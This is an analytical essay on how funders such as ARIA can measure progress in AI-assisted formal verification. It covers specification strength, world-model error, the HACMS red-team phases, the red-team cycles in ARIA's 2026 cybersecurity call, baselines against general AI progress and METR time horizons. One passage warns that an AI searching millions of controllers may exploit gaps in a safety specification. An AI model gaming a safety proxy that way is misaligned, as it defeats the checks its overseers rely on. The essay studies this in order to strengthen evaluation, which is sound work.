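Specifications now look like a bigger obstacle than proofs, at least for software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the key challenge for reliable AI-written code is translating what users want into checkable specifications.

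### Estimates for the whole programme

Dalrymple also tried to quantify the programme's overall effect. In the original thesis, two rivals each choose between mainstream AI and AI that operates only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their choice depends partly on how many years of research it would take to end the period of acute risk safely, and on what share of unconstrained AI's profits they could earn in the meantime. Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%. The actual figures after success would be 10 years and 20%.

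Appendix B of the thesis explains the calculation. It discounts future value at 5.33% a year, which was the US federal funds rate at the time. If the research takes T years and players keep a share α₀ of the profits during that period, the share of long-run value they keep is

$$\alpha = \gamma^T + (1-\gamma^T)\,\alpha_0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.0533}$$

Dalrymple's model gives 23% with 30 years of research and a 3% profit share, and 54% with 13 years and 6%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter research time. Cutting the years alone would raise the figure to 52%, while doubling the profit share alone would raise it to only 26%. On this model, a funder should care much more about the expected research time than about early profits.

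The appendix uses a profit share of 16.9% for the reality after success, while the main figure shows 20%. The difference has little effect, since the results are 66% and 68%. The assumed chance of an accident with mainstream AI matters more. As it rises, the game changes from one in which each player gains by abandoning the safer path to one in which neither does.

The thesis cites no survey for the starting values, so they appear to be Dalrymple's judgement. In the revised thesis, Ammann gives no updated value or measurement for either estimate, and considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The estimates were meant to show how the programme could create that consensus, so the programme no longer seems to be using them as a target.

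ARIA could ask the same group of experts each year how long they expect the research to take. Their estimates might fall because of general AI progress, so ARIA would also need to ask for their reasons. To measure competitiveness, a team could run certified and uncertified controllers on the same power-grid task. If the uncertified controller saved £10m a year and the certified one saved £2m, the certified controller would achieve 20% of the uncertified one's savings, although one grid can't represent the whole economy.

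### Weak specifications and unchecked world models

A serious objection to most of these measures is that they concern proofs, while real-world safety may depend more on the assumptions behind those proofs. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about a system's starting state would be very difficult. If this is right, the number of proofs could grow many times over without making guarantees about the physical world much stronger.

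Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that one type of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Some defenders accept that the limited use of formal methods is evidence of real difficulty. They reply that AI is greatly reducing the work needed to prove theorems and translate ideas into formal language, while stronger attackers are making verification more necessary. This is a good answer to the objection that formal methods take too much work, but making proofs easier doesn't provide scientific knowledge, such as how a cell works.

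A better reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is to start with tasks that need only a simple world model, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in permitted locations. Dalrymple's criteria for application areas also ruled out problems where the basic science is unsettled, or where small errors in the starting data would cause large errors in the prediction. This approach accepts much of Dickson's argument and limits the programme to cases that the argument affects less. Power grids fit these criteria fairly well, because engineers understand the physics and the main difficulty is the number of parts. The data can still be wrong, for example if the network model leaves out newly installed rooftop solar panels.

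The 2026 benchmarks support the part of the objection about specifications, since AI can now write proofs much more reliably than specifications. They provide almost no evidence about physical world models, because none of the tasks involved one. To answer the objection, a programme would have to measure specifications and world models directly.

Ma and colleagues describe several checks of a specification's strength that could also serve as progress measures. The simplest is to test whether the specification rejects the original faulty program. Another is to change one operator at a time in a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and count how many altered versions the specification rejects. They also had AI auditors write and label correct and faulty programs, then tested whether the verifier's results matched the labels.

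To test a specification for power grid controllers, an outside group could supply 50 acceptable controllers and 50 with known faults. A specification that defines a blackout only by frequency would accept a controller that lets the voltage collapse. The funder should look at both the share of faulty controllers accepted and the share of acceptable ones rejected, because a specification that rejected every controller would catch all 50 faulty ones but be useless.

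Even a specification that rejects 48 of the 50 examples may offer less protection than one would expect from that score. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for safety can work well in normal situations and fail once an AI system optimises for it. An AI that searches millions of controllers for one that satisfies the specification may select one that falls in a gap the 50 examples missed. Attack tests are useful partly because a human or AI attacker also searches for such gaps.

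Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradict each other. This helped uncover errors that human reviewers had missed. It doesn't measure how strong a specification is, though, since one that requires nothing is easy to satisfy.

World models need to be checked against reality. This can be easy for software. Ma and colleagues compared a model of each repaired function with the real one on at least 100,000 generated inputs. It is harder for a power grid, because the operator has only one history to test against and the events that matter are rare.

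If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3/N. A year has 17,520 half-hour steps, so a year without errors would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 5,800 per step. Over the 48 steps in a day, that allows a risk of up to 0.8%. The earlier proof allowed a blackout risk of 0.01% a day. Showing that the risk from model error is no higher than this would require about 1.4 million steps without an error. That would take 82 years, and the grid would change a great deal in that time.

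Engineers can get stronger evidence by combining data from similar grids or testing individual components under extreme conditions. They can rely on physical theory in addition to past records. But a team that publishes only the proved risk of 0.01% misleads readers. It should publish the limit that the data supports alongside that figure and, once the system is running, report how often its monitors detect something the model had ruled out.

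Verified software has a smaller version of this problem. According to ARIA, the official description of a processor's behaviour is typically hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that emerge when two implementations behave differently. Any mistake researchers make in formalising this description carries over to proofs about programs running on the processor.

For a cybersecurity project, completed systems and specification strength are probably the most informative measures. For a grid controller, I would add world-model error before adding more measures of proof output.

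| Measure | What to count | What an improvement would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory reuse | Later results that depend on earlier ones | Separate projects are forming one theory | Only theorists may be using it |
| Guarantee levels | World-model, specification and verifier levels | Stronger kinds of argument are available | A sound method can contain a wrong model |
| Problem size | Largest certified test case, with its cost | The method is nearing useful sizes | The next size may be unaffordable |
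| Scope and scale | Kinds of system verified, and closeness to use | Verification is reaching new or more practical systems | Targets change, and one axis can rise alone |
| Proof cost | Pounds per verified line, including computing | More software is worth verifying | Specification and maintenance costs may stay high |
| Completed systems | Benchmark systems with every property proved | AI can verify whole systems | Weak specifications make the task easier |
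| Specification strength | Faulty versions rejected and correct ones accepted | Proofs rule out more real failures | The test covers only known faults |
| World-model error | Wrong predictions on new data | Proofs apply more closely to the real system | Rare events may be missing from the data |
| Programme estimates | Expected research time and share of profits | Experts find the approach more credible | Opinions may change for other reasons |

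## Testing verified systems against attackers at fixed intervals

A funder can hire a red team, an independent group that tests the claims made for a system by trying to break it, to look for faults that the funder's own tests of a specification would miss. If the red team attacks at the end of every phase, its results can help the funder decide what to pay for in the next one.

A red team can test the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose engineers prove that a server never lets anyone log in without a valid password. The specification may not mention password resets. The threat model, the set of powers the engineers assume an attacker has, may leave out those of a customer with an account. The server also runs on an operating system that nobody has verified. An attacker could exploit any of these gaps without finding an error in the proof.

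*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr used a random testing tool to find 325 bugs in C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no bugs in its middle stages, where every other compiler had them. The proof was sound, but users were still exposed to the bugs outside it.

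### HACMS, 2012 to 2017

DARPA used repeated attacks to judge a whole research programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which tried to protect vehicles from hackers. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines "high assurance" as meaning functionally correct, with appropriate safety and security properties. The agency funded the work largely because seL4 and CompCert already existed, which suggested that researchers could verify software that people would use.

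Under the threat model, attackers had complete knowledge of each vehicle, including its source code, but no physical access. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once. DARPA also assumed that the hardware was correct, to limit the programme's scope.

Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. They developed their methods on an open-source vehicle, and experts with access to a restricted one then applied the methods to it. The programme included cars, but Fisher and colleagues give detailed results only for the aircraft. These were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

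DARPA began by having professional penetration testers attack the unmodified vehicles to establish a baseline. The team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In one demonstration, they connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Without this baseline, a later failed attack might have shown only that the attackers lacked skill.

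The rest of the programme had three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, researchers had to hand working vehicles to the red team, which tested whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to break into. Testing whether they still worked matters because a drone that ignored every command would be secure but useless.

In Phase 1, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's flight and communication software in a new language designed to prevent memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It had most of the original functions, though only about 80% of the ability to follow a route by GPS. The team proved three main properties:

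- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually affect its motors.

The third property does not cover radio jamming, which can stop a message from arriving. The researchers delivered the quadcopter after 16 months, leaving time for a six-week attack before the phase ended. The red team again had the source code and design documents, and this time it failed to break in. A penetration testing expert at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

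DARPA could reasonably conclude that the methods worked when researchers were free to replace most of a small vehicle's software, but not yet that proof was responsible for the whole improvement. The original quadcopter had almost no security, so engineers could have made it much safer without using proofs, just by adding authentication. The result justified a harder test, but it was weak evidence about larger aircraft that run a lot of old code.

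The researchers ran that test in Phase 2. They gave the quadcopter a second computer and deliberately added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux. The seL4 microkernel kept this application in one partition and the security-critical code in another. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly, and the team flew it 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

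The red team spent six weeks trying to break in remotely and failed. DARPA also gave the team administrator access to the Linux partition, as though it had already broken in, so it could run any code there. The team still could not escape the partition or disrupt the vehicles. During a flight test, it destroyed the quadcopter's camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working.

The Phase 2 result is better evidence for formal verification than the Phase 1 result, because the attackers were trying to defeat the separation that seL4's proof was supposed to guarantee. It also addressed a practical problem, because if verified code can confine unverified code, a manufacturer can protect an existing aircraft without rewriting all of its software. Fisher and colleagues say that the successes of the first two phases led researchers to start working with military partners in Phase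 3.

In Phase 3, the Boeing team replaced the outer loops of the helicopter's flight-control software and added a verified geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area even if other software fails. The threat model expanded to include insiders and suppliers. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone. The demonstration tested specific scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than six weeks in which attackers chose their own methods.

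Researchers also studied whether HACMS technology could help other military systems, such as ground robots and satellites. Each study reported which tools would be useful, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. The studies gave the people running those systems a basis for deciding what to adopt.

The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and the Linux software was still unverified at the end. The geofence proof limits where the helicopter can go, but a hacked aircraft could still cause other problems for a pilot inside its zone. Fisher and colleagues describe no attack result that would have made DARPA end the programme, so it is unclear whether HACMS's tests, though well designed, were strict gates.

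### ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call

Kathleen Fisher, that account's lead author, is now ARIA's chief executive. When ARIA moved Safeguarded AI's applications work towards cybersecurity, it cited HACMS as evidence that verified systems can survive serious attacks. ARIA published its cybersecurity call in May 2026, based on the hypothesis that AI can make this kind of defence practical at scale.

ARIA offered £20m in total. It planned to give three to six building teams, which it calls Blue Teams, about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and to pay one central red team £2m to £3m. Computing could cost a team up to £200,000 per cycle, or £1.6m over eight cycles, which is roughly half of a typical grant.

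Each eight-week cycle starts with an agreed target. For its first target, a team states the threat model, the exact properties it will prove and everything it will leave unproved. It must also state whether the proof applies to the source code or to the compiled program, since a compiler can introduce faults.

The team then has six weeks to build and verify the component. The red team can watch throughout, which gives it time to understand the system and prepare. In week seven the red team attacks and writes a report. The report must cover both failed and successful attempts, with enough material to reproduce any break. In week eight the building team studies the report, works out what to improve and discusses its next target with ARIA, which must approve the choice.

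ARIA's example targets show how much even a good proof can leave out. One is a server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The proof would cover how the server reads messages and sets up connections. It would assume that the cryptography is correct, and it would exclude the operating system, the hardware and side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing. Another example would guarantee that every output of an AI system passes through a chain of safety checks, but not that the checks are effective.

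A successful attack can therefore mean several things, and ARIA should respond differently to each. The examples below involve SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers.

| What the red team finds | Example in a verified SSH server | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the proof checker | The checker accepted an invalid proof | Recheck every proof that relied on that checker |
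| A gap in the specification | The server correctly follows rules that permit a dangerous request | Correct the rules and look for the same gap in other teams' work |
| A false assumption | An unverified encryption library leaks a key | Verify or replace the library, or make a narrower claim |
| An attack outside the threat model | Someone logs in with an administrator's stolen laptop | Decide whether the threat model is realistic enough |

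One specification gap in an early cycle would be a useful lesson. But if the red team were still finding gaps in most systems after six cycles, ARIA would have reason to doubt its hypothesis, because faster proofs would not be making the systems much safer. ARIA wants the red team to advise it on patterns across teams, so ARIA should be able to notice such a pattern.

The red team must be a separate organisation from the building teams, and it works under a service contract with payments tied to the cycles. This protects it from pressure by the teams it attacks. It is less independent of ARIA, which pays it and would like the programme to succeed. DARPA's red team was presumably in a similar position. Publishing the attack reports would help outsiders judge how hard the red team had tried. ARIA says the reports should be clear enough to serve as an external record, but it requires publication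 only of specifications and proofs.

### Eight cycles at most

The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026 and the programme ends in late November 2027. With no gaps between cycles, the dates would be:

| Cycle | Building starts | Attack starts | Review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 September 2026 | 13 October | 26 October |
| 2 | 27 October | 8 December | 21 December |
| 3 | 22 December | 2 February 2027 | 15 February |
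| 4 | 16 February | 30 March | 12 April |
| 5 | 13 April | 25 May | 7 June |
| 6 | 8 June | 20 July | 2 August |
| 7 | 3 August | 14 September | 27 September |
| 8 | 28 September | 9 November | 22 November |

Eight cycles would take 64 of the 65 weeks available. ARIA also plans short breaks around major events, an interim workshop and a final period for reporting, so seven full cycles may be more realistic.

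The interim milestone comes after the third cycle, in about mid-February 2027. By then ARIA should have three attack reports on each of the original teams, and more than half the money will be unspent. If ARIA then gave a team the 60 days' notice in its standard grant letter, work would end in mid-April, around the end of the fourth cycle. For a £3m grant spent evenly, stopping would save about £1.5m. That makes February a good time for a gate, but the call sets no stopping criterion for the milestone.

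Teams that join later will have fewer cycles in which to produce results. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, lists 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for second-round applications and 30 November as the date applicants will be told the result. If contracts take up to four weeks, as ARIA allowed in the first round, a new team would sign in late December, after the third cycle had begun. Its first full cycle would start in February, leaving it five at most. ARIA had originally expected to review later applications about once a month, but it now does so quarterly, so a team that misses a cut-off could lose one or two cycles.

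ARIA says on its programme page that it is funding eight research projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It does not say whether the eight include the red team. The phrase "research projects" suggests not, because the red team has a service contract. But eight building teams at the planned minimum of £2.5m each would use up the whole £20m and leave nothing for the red team. Seven building teams and a red team would cost at least £19.5m. ARIA has therefore either counted the red team, made some awards smaller than planned, or added money. On its *Funded projects* page, ARIA invites applications only from building teams, so it has probably filled the red-team role.

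The first cycle should have finished in late October, but ARIA's funding page still listed no results in December 2026. No public evidence yet shows whether the verified components withstood the attacks.

ARIA says it will judge success by how well each system stands up to the red team, the quality of the specification and threat model, the strength of the proof, the difference AI made, the system's performance and the chance that people will adopt it. The criteria have no weights or minimum scores. It is reasonable that a team could survive every attack and still do badly because nobody wants its component, but without minimum scores, a team that repeatedly loses to the red team could also argue that it did well on everything else.

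### Targets that fit six weeks

Short cycles are useful mainly because they let teams set more ambitious targets as AI improves. A team that fixed its targets in September 2026 might spend most of 2027 on work that a newer model could do in an afternoon. Regular attacks also help teams find a bad assumption before they build several more components on it. HACMS vehicles went 18 months between attacks, although the researchers could test their own work in the meantime.

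The main disadvantage is that the most important targets may be too large for one cycle. Three people working for six weeks provide about a third of a person-year. To verify something that took 27 person-years, as seL4 did, they would need AI to make them nearly 80 times as productive. With the building time from all eight cycles, they would need only a tenfold improvement. A team might therefore be able to verify a new microkernel over the whole programme but not in one cycle, and choose a small parser instead.

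ARIA partly avoids this by allowing targets that build on one another. A team could verify how an SSH server reads incoming messages, then how it authenticates users, and eventually the complete server. Each piece would be useful alone, and the red team could attack it. The risk is that the pieces are easy to verify separately and the difficult part is how they interact. For example, ARIA wants the SSH proof to cover simultaneous events, which may involve several pieces.

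Teams should record each target they reject, the reason, and an estimate of the time it would need, to help show whether the six-week limit is distorting their choices. If they often reject the most valuable targets as too big for one cycle, ARIA should let a team keep the same target for two or three cycles. The red team could still attack the unfinished work every eight weeks. ARIA should also record how many components later become part of a larger verified system, since 40 unconnected parts might protect very little.

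### What a failed attack is worth

If a red team breaks a system, the system was breakable. If it fails, the system may be secure or the attackers may have missed something. How much a failure should reassure the funder depends on how often the red team finds flaws that are there. Write f for the chance, before the attack, that the system has a flaw attackers could use, and d for the chance that the red team would find such a flaw. After a failed attack, the chance that a flaw remains is

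$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}$$

Suppose a verified system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw before the red team attacks it. If the team finds 80% of flaws, a failed attack lowers that chance to 17%. If it finds only 30%, the chance is still 41%. A second failed attack by the same team is weaker evidence than the first, because the team may well miss a flaw again for the same reason.

ARIA's red team has less time than DARPA's did. It gets one week to attack several finished components, compared with six weeks on the vehicles. Watching the components develop should help, and so should AI. But if a £2.5m red-team budget covers eight cycles, it provides about £62,500 per attack with five building teams, or £39,000 with eight. A building team with a £3m grant has £375,000 per cycle, about ten times the latter figure. ARIA originally planned for the red team to handle three to five building teams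 at once, so if it has funded seven or eight, it should expand the red team or have it attack fewer systems more thoroughly.

A baseline would help to show how good the attackers are. ARIA's call does not describe one, but the red team could spend the same week attacking the kind of ordinary SSH server that the verified one is meant to replace. Breaking only the ordinary server would be evidence of an improvement, but the funder would learn little if the team broke neither. A baseline is harder to arrange for a new kind of component that does not replace an existing one.

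The funder can also measure d directly by planting flaws. Suppose an outside engineer makes ten altered copies of earlier systems, each with a known gap in the specification or a false assumption, and mixes them with unaltered ones. If the red team finds only three of the ten flaws, its failure to break a new system is weak evidence that the system is secure. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so 30% is probably an upper estimate of d.

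Attack results also go out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range to date (a simulated network for practising attacks). This does not show that AI can break verified software, which lacks many of the usual bugs. But a system that survived an attack using the models available in October 2026 may not survive one using those available a year later.

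Testing in cycles is a poor way to catch flaws in older systems unless the red team returns to them. Once a building team has moved to its next target, a report from the first cycle could remain the only evidence about a component that customers later install. The red team should attack at least one older system in every cycle and, at the end of the programme, everything that teams intend to release. Each report should record the date, the AI models, hours and computing used, and the parts of the system that nobody tried to attack, so that later readers can tell whether a failed attack was thorough or quick.

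### Missed goals and new targets

Changing targets every eight weeks can make a weak record look strong. Suppose a team takes on eight targets, completes three, weakens the specifications of two to prove them in time, and abandons the other three. If it reports only the finished components, it will show five successes and no failures, even though it proved what it set out to prove for only three of the eight targets.

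This can happen even when teams are honest. Week eight is for deciding what to do next, and an interesting new target is more appealing than a post-mortem on the old one. ARIA helps choose every target, so its staff may be reluctant to call a choice a mistake. In HACMS, the researchers had to bring back the same vehicles at the end of every phase, which made a missed goal hard to hide. ARIA gave up some of that discipline to gain flexibility.

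A team may have good reasons to drop a target. A general AI tool may have become able to verify it, or the stakeholders whom ARIA consults, such as infrastructure operators, may have explained that the component would not protect them. Targets dropped for these reasons should count differently from failed proofs, but only if someone recorded the reason when the team decided.

A simple ledger would be enough. On the first day of each cycle, the team would enter its target, threat model, specification and the properties it intended to prove, and ARIA would lock the entry. On the last day, the team would mark each property as proved, weakened, unfinished or dropped, and give the reason. ARIA already requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so it could publish the ledger with them with little extra work.

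The ledger would also make the February milestone easier to use. ARIA could stop or redirect a team that had completed none of its first three targets as declared, unless the team had a good reason, such as one difficult target that was clearly progressing. It could give more money to a team whose systems had survived attacks and attracted a serious user. ARIA has said it may add funding when a team reaches a clear turning point in its technology and deployment, but it has not published an equally specific condition for cutting funding.

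## Separating a programme's progress from general AI progress

A team can deliver every promised proof on time and still add very little if general AI models could have done the same work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result amid rumours, which turned out to be true, that AI had solved one of the biggest problems in their field. A funder backing them could have reported a success, but the milestone alone would not have shown how little time the team had gained on outside tools.

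To measure what a programme adds, the funder needs a baseline of what someone outside it could do at the same date, on the same tasks and budget, with generally available AI tools. The funder should rerun this baseline at every gate, because by the end of a two-year project the original one shows only what the tools could do two years earlier.

### Baselines in ARIA's machine-learning call

Dalrymple included part of this method in the £18m machine-learning call. Applicants had to propose quantitative metrics for each of four technical objectives and use off-the-shelf tools to set a baseline for each metric. Dalrymple then asked them to predict how the metrics would change over two years through both their own work and general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown".

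The choice of metrics was left to applicants. These examples, for the imaginary grid project, are invented.

| Objective | Possible metric | Off-the-shelf baseline |
|---|---|---|
| World modelling | Share of real grid disturbances that the model predicts within its stated range | A general AI model working from the same engineering documents |
| Coherent reasoning | Error in the calculated blackout risk, on grids small enough to work out exactly | A general AI model writing ordinary simulation code |
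| Safety verification | Share of 100 safe controllers certified within a fixed budget | A general AI model with a public proof checker |
| Policy training | Money saved by a certified controller | An AI agent running the simulated grid without a certificate |

The last baseline follows a comparison that Dalrymple suggested in the first-phase call, between certified controllers and language models acting as agents.

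Asking for a forecast was a good idea. An applicant who expected most of the progress to come from general AI would have had to say so before receiving any money, or make a prediction that ARIA could later check. But the call did not ask anyone to rerun the baseline. It also let applicants answer the last question with a single forecast that combined both sources of progress, when two separate forecasts would have been much more useful.

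Applicants also had a reason to set the baseline low, since that would make their later progress look larger. They could do this without cheating, by spending an afternoon prompting a general model and a year improving their own tool. An outside tester should therefore run the baseline, using the best public model available and taking a reasonable amount of time to get good results from it. Some of the tasks should be new each time, in case AI companies have trained on the old ones.

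### A score that rises from 20% to 70%

Suppose a team building a verification tool starts with an off-the-shelf model that can certify 20 of 100 test controllers. After 12 months, the team's tool certifies 70, well above its milestone of 50. The tester reruns the baseline and finds that the newest general model, without the team's tool, certifies 60, so the team can claim only about 10 points of the 50-point rise.

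Those 10 points could be partly luck. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Comparing the results task by task is more precise. If the team's tool certified 15 controllers that the baseline missed, and the baseline certified five that the tool missed, the standard error falls to about 4 points and the lead is probably real.

The team's lead is also only three months if the baseline keeps rising by 40 points a year, as it did over the past year. At that rate, the baseline would reach 90% nine months after the gate, before a two-year award ended. This projection is rough because the last few controllers may be much harder than the rest, but the funder should take seriously the possibility that the baseline will catch up.

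The picture changes if the team's tool runs on a general model, as most would. Dalrymple even asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work. The tester can then try the old and new models with and without the team's additions:

| General model used | Alone | With the team's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | 20% | 35% |
| Available at month 12 | 60% | 70% |

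The team's additions raised the score by 15 points with the old model and 10 with the new one, which suggests that they are becoming redundant. However, they removed 19% of the old model's failures and 25% of the new model's. If each failure means an expert has to spend a week on the controller, the additions now save a slightly larger share of that work. The funder should decide beforehand whether to judge progress by points gained or by the share of failures removed.

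### The chance that the result arrives anyway

The continuation rule compared the expected benefit of finishing a project with the remaining cost, and left out what would happen without the project. Let q be the chance that general AI would deliver the same result anyway, at the same time and on the same terms. If q is independent of whether the team succeeds, the funder should continue only when

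$$(1-q)\,p_1V > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1-\frac{C}{p_1V}$$

In the illustrative project, £18m of work remains, success is worth £150m, and a project that has passed the good gate has about a 31% chance of success. The expected benefit is £46m if q is zero. The funder should stop once q is above

$$1-\frac{18}{0.31\times150}\approx 61\%$$

Continuing is worth £14m after costs if q is 30% but loses £9m if q is 80%, even though the team is equally likely to succeed in both cases.

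The limit on q is lower before Phase 1, because the funder has yet to pay for the gate and the projects that will fail it. The whole plan is then worth starting only if q is below about 53%. Rerunning the baseline at the gate can make the plan worth starting at a higher expected q. For example, a funder might think q is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, which averages 55%. If the funder never learns which is right, the plan loses about £0.3m on average. If a rerun would settle it, the funder could stop in the 90% case, and the plan would be worth about £1.5m.

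A baseline score is not an estimate of q. In the example above, the outside tools certified 60% of the controllers, but the chance that the tools would reach the required standard by the deadline could be much higher or lower than 60%. Two or three reruns would show how quickly the tools were improving, but the funder would still have to use judgement to estimate q.

#### When the two outcomes are linked

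It is convenient to assume that the team's success and general AI's success are independent, but this is probably wrong, because both are more likely to solve a problem that turns out to be easier than expected. Suppose general AI has a 50% chance of delivering overall, but a 75% chance in the cases where the team would succeed. The formula should use the 75% as q. The expected gain then falls from £23m to about £12m, so the funder should stop even though the overall 50% is below the limit. For a project that depends on something AI companies lack, such as confidential data from a grid operator, q could be lower than the overall chance.

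The programme can also improve the general models that serve as its baseline. ARIA planned to release its toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple said in the November 2025 interview with ARIA that AI companies could use it to train models in formal reasoning. If they did, subtracting the general models' improvement from the programme's results would count one of the programme's successes against it. A tester could check for this by giving new models matched tasks in ARIA's language and in an established one such as Lean. If the models had improved equally in both, the programme probably wasn't the cause.

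#### Earlier delivery, openness and public control

The formula treats the team's result as worthless if general AI delivers the same thing. That is too harsh if the team delivers it sooner. Write R for what the team's version would still be worth in that case. The rule becomes

$$p_1\,[(1-q)V+qR] > C$$

If the £150m benefit comes as £15m a year for ten years, finishing two years before general AI makes R £30m and raises the limit on q from 61% to 76%. A lead of about four years would justify the £18m even if general AI were certain to reach the same result. But the three-month lead in the worked example is worth less than £4m and raises the limit only to 63%.

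R might also include the value of a version that anyone can inspect, or that a public body controls. The planned machine-learning organisation was to have strong security and a board whose only task was to ensure that it released its technology in society's interest. A company selling a model with the same abilities might have neither.

Two things limit this extra value. The funder may be able to get the same openness for less. If a company would license its tool publicly for £5m, for example, openness adds at most £5m to R. And a second, more careful supplier does little to prevent misuse once a less careful one is selling the same capability.

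### METR's measurements of task length

The evidence Dalrymple gave ARIA for cancelling the machine-learning area came mainly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Dalrymple said that every frontier model from the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that METR's measurements of the last four or five showed the same pattern.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve of the form

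$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where t is the human time, b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Wijk and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information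 that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The forecast that ARIA wanted from applicants depends heavily on the doubling time. Over two years, a horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. An applicant who had sensibly used the published trend in spring 2025 would have badly underestimated the outside baseline.

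Specialists made the same mistake over much shorter periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. By early March, METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a strong reason to rerun baselines instead of relying on forecasts of them.

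#### How far to trust the figures

The estimates are least certain for the best models. In the January 2026 revision, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help to correct this.

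Errors in the human times have little effect on the measured rate of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that these errors could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the latest rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

However, a tenfold increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR put the original GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 may have come from progress through this easier range.

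Real work is a harder test than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and compares estimates based on METR's chart with company data. The estimated lengths were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. If the length of real tasks that models can complete were growing at the same rate as in METR's chart, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the chart. Naam found that it was growing much more slowly at OpenAI, so the delay could be longer.

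The suite's biggest limitation for provable safety is that it was not designed to measure any of the four objectives in the machine-learning call. Dalrymple cites no rerun baseline for those objectives in the interview. The METR trend was a good reason to expect better general models, but only indirect evidence that those models would write accurate world models or train certified controllers.

METR's 50% time horizon is better evidence about searching for proofs. Failing half the time is a serious problem in most jobs, but a proof checker can reject failed proofs with little computation, and the model can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because results vary by task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,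 and had mixed results on the rest, which is where repeated attempts mainly help.

### Machine-checked proofs and falling prices

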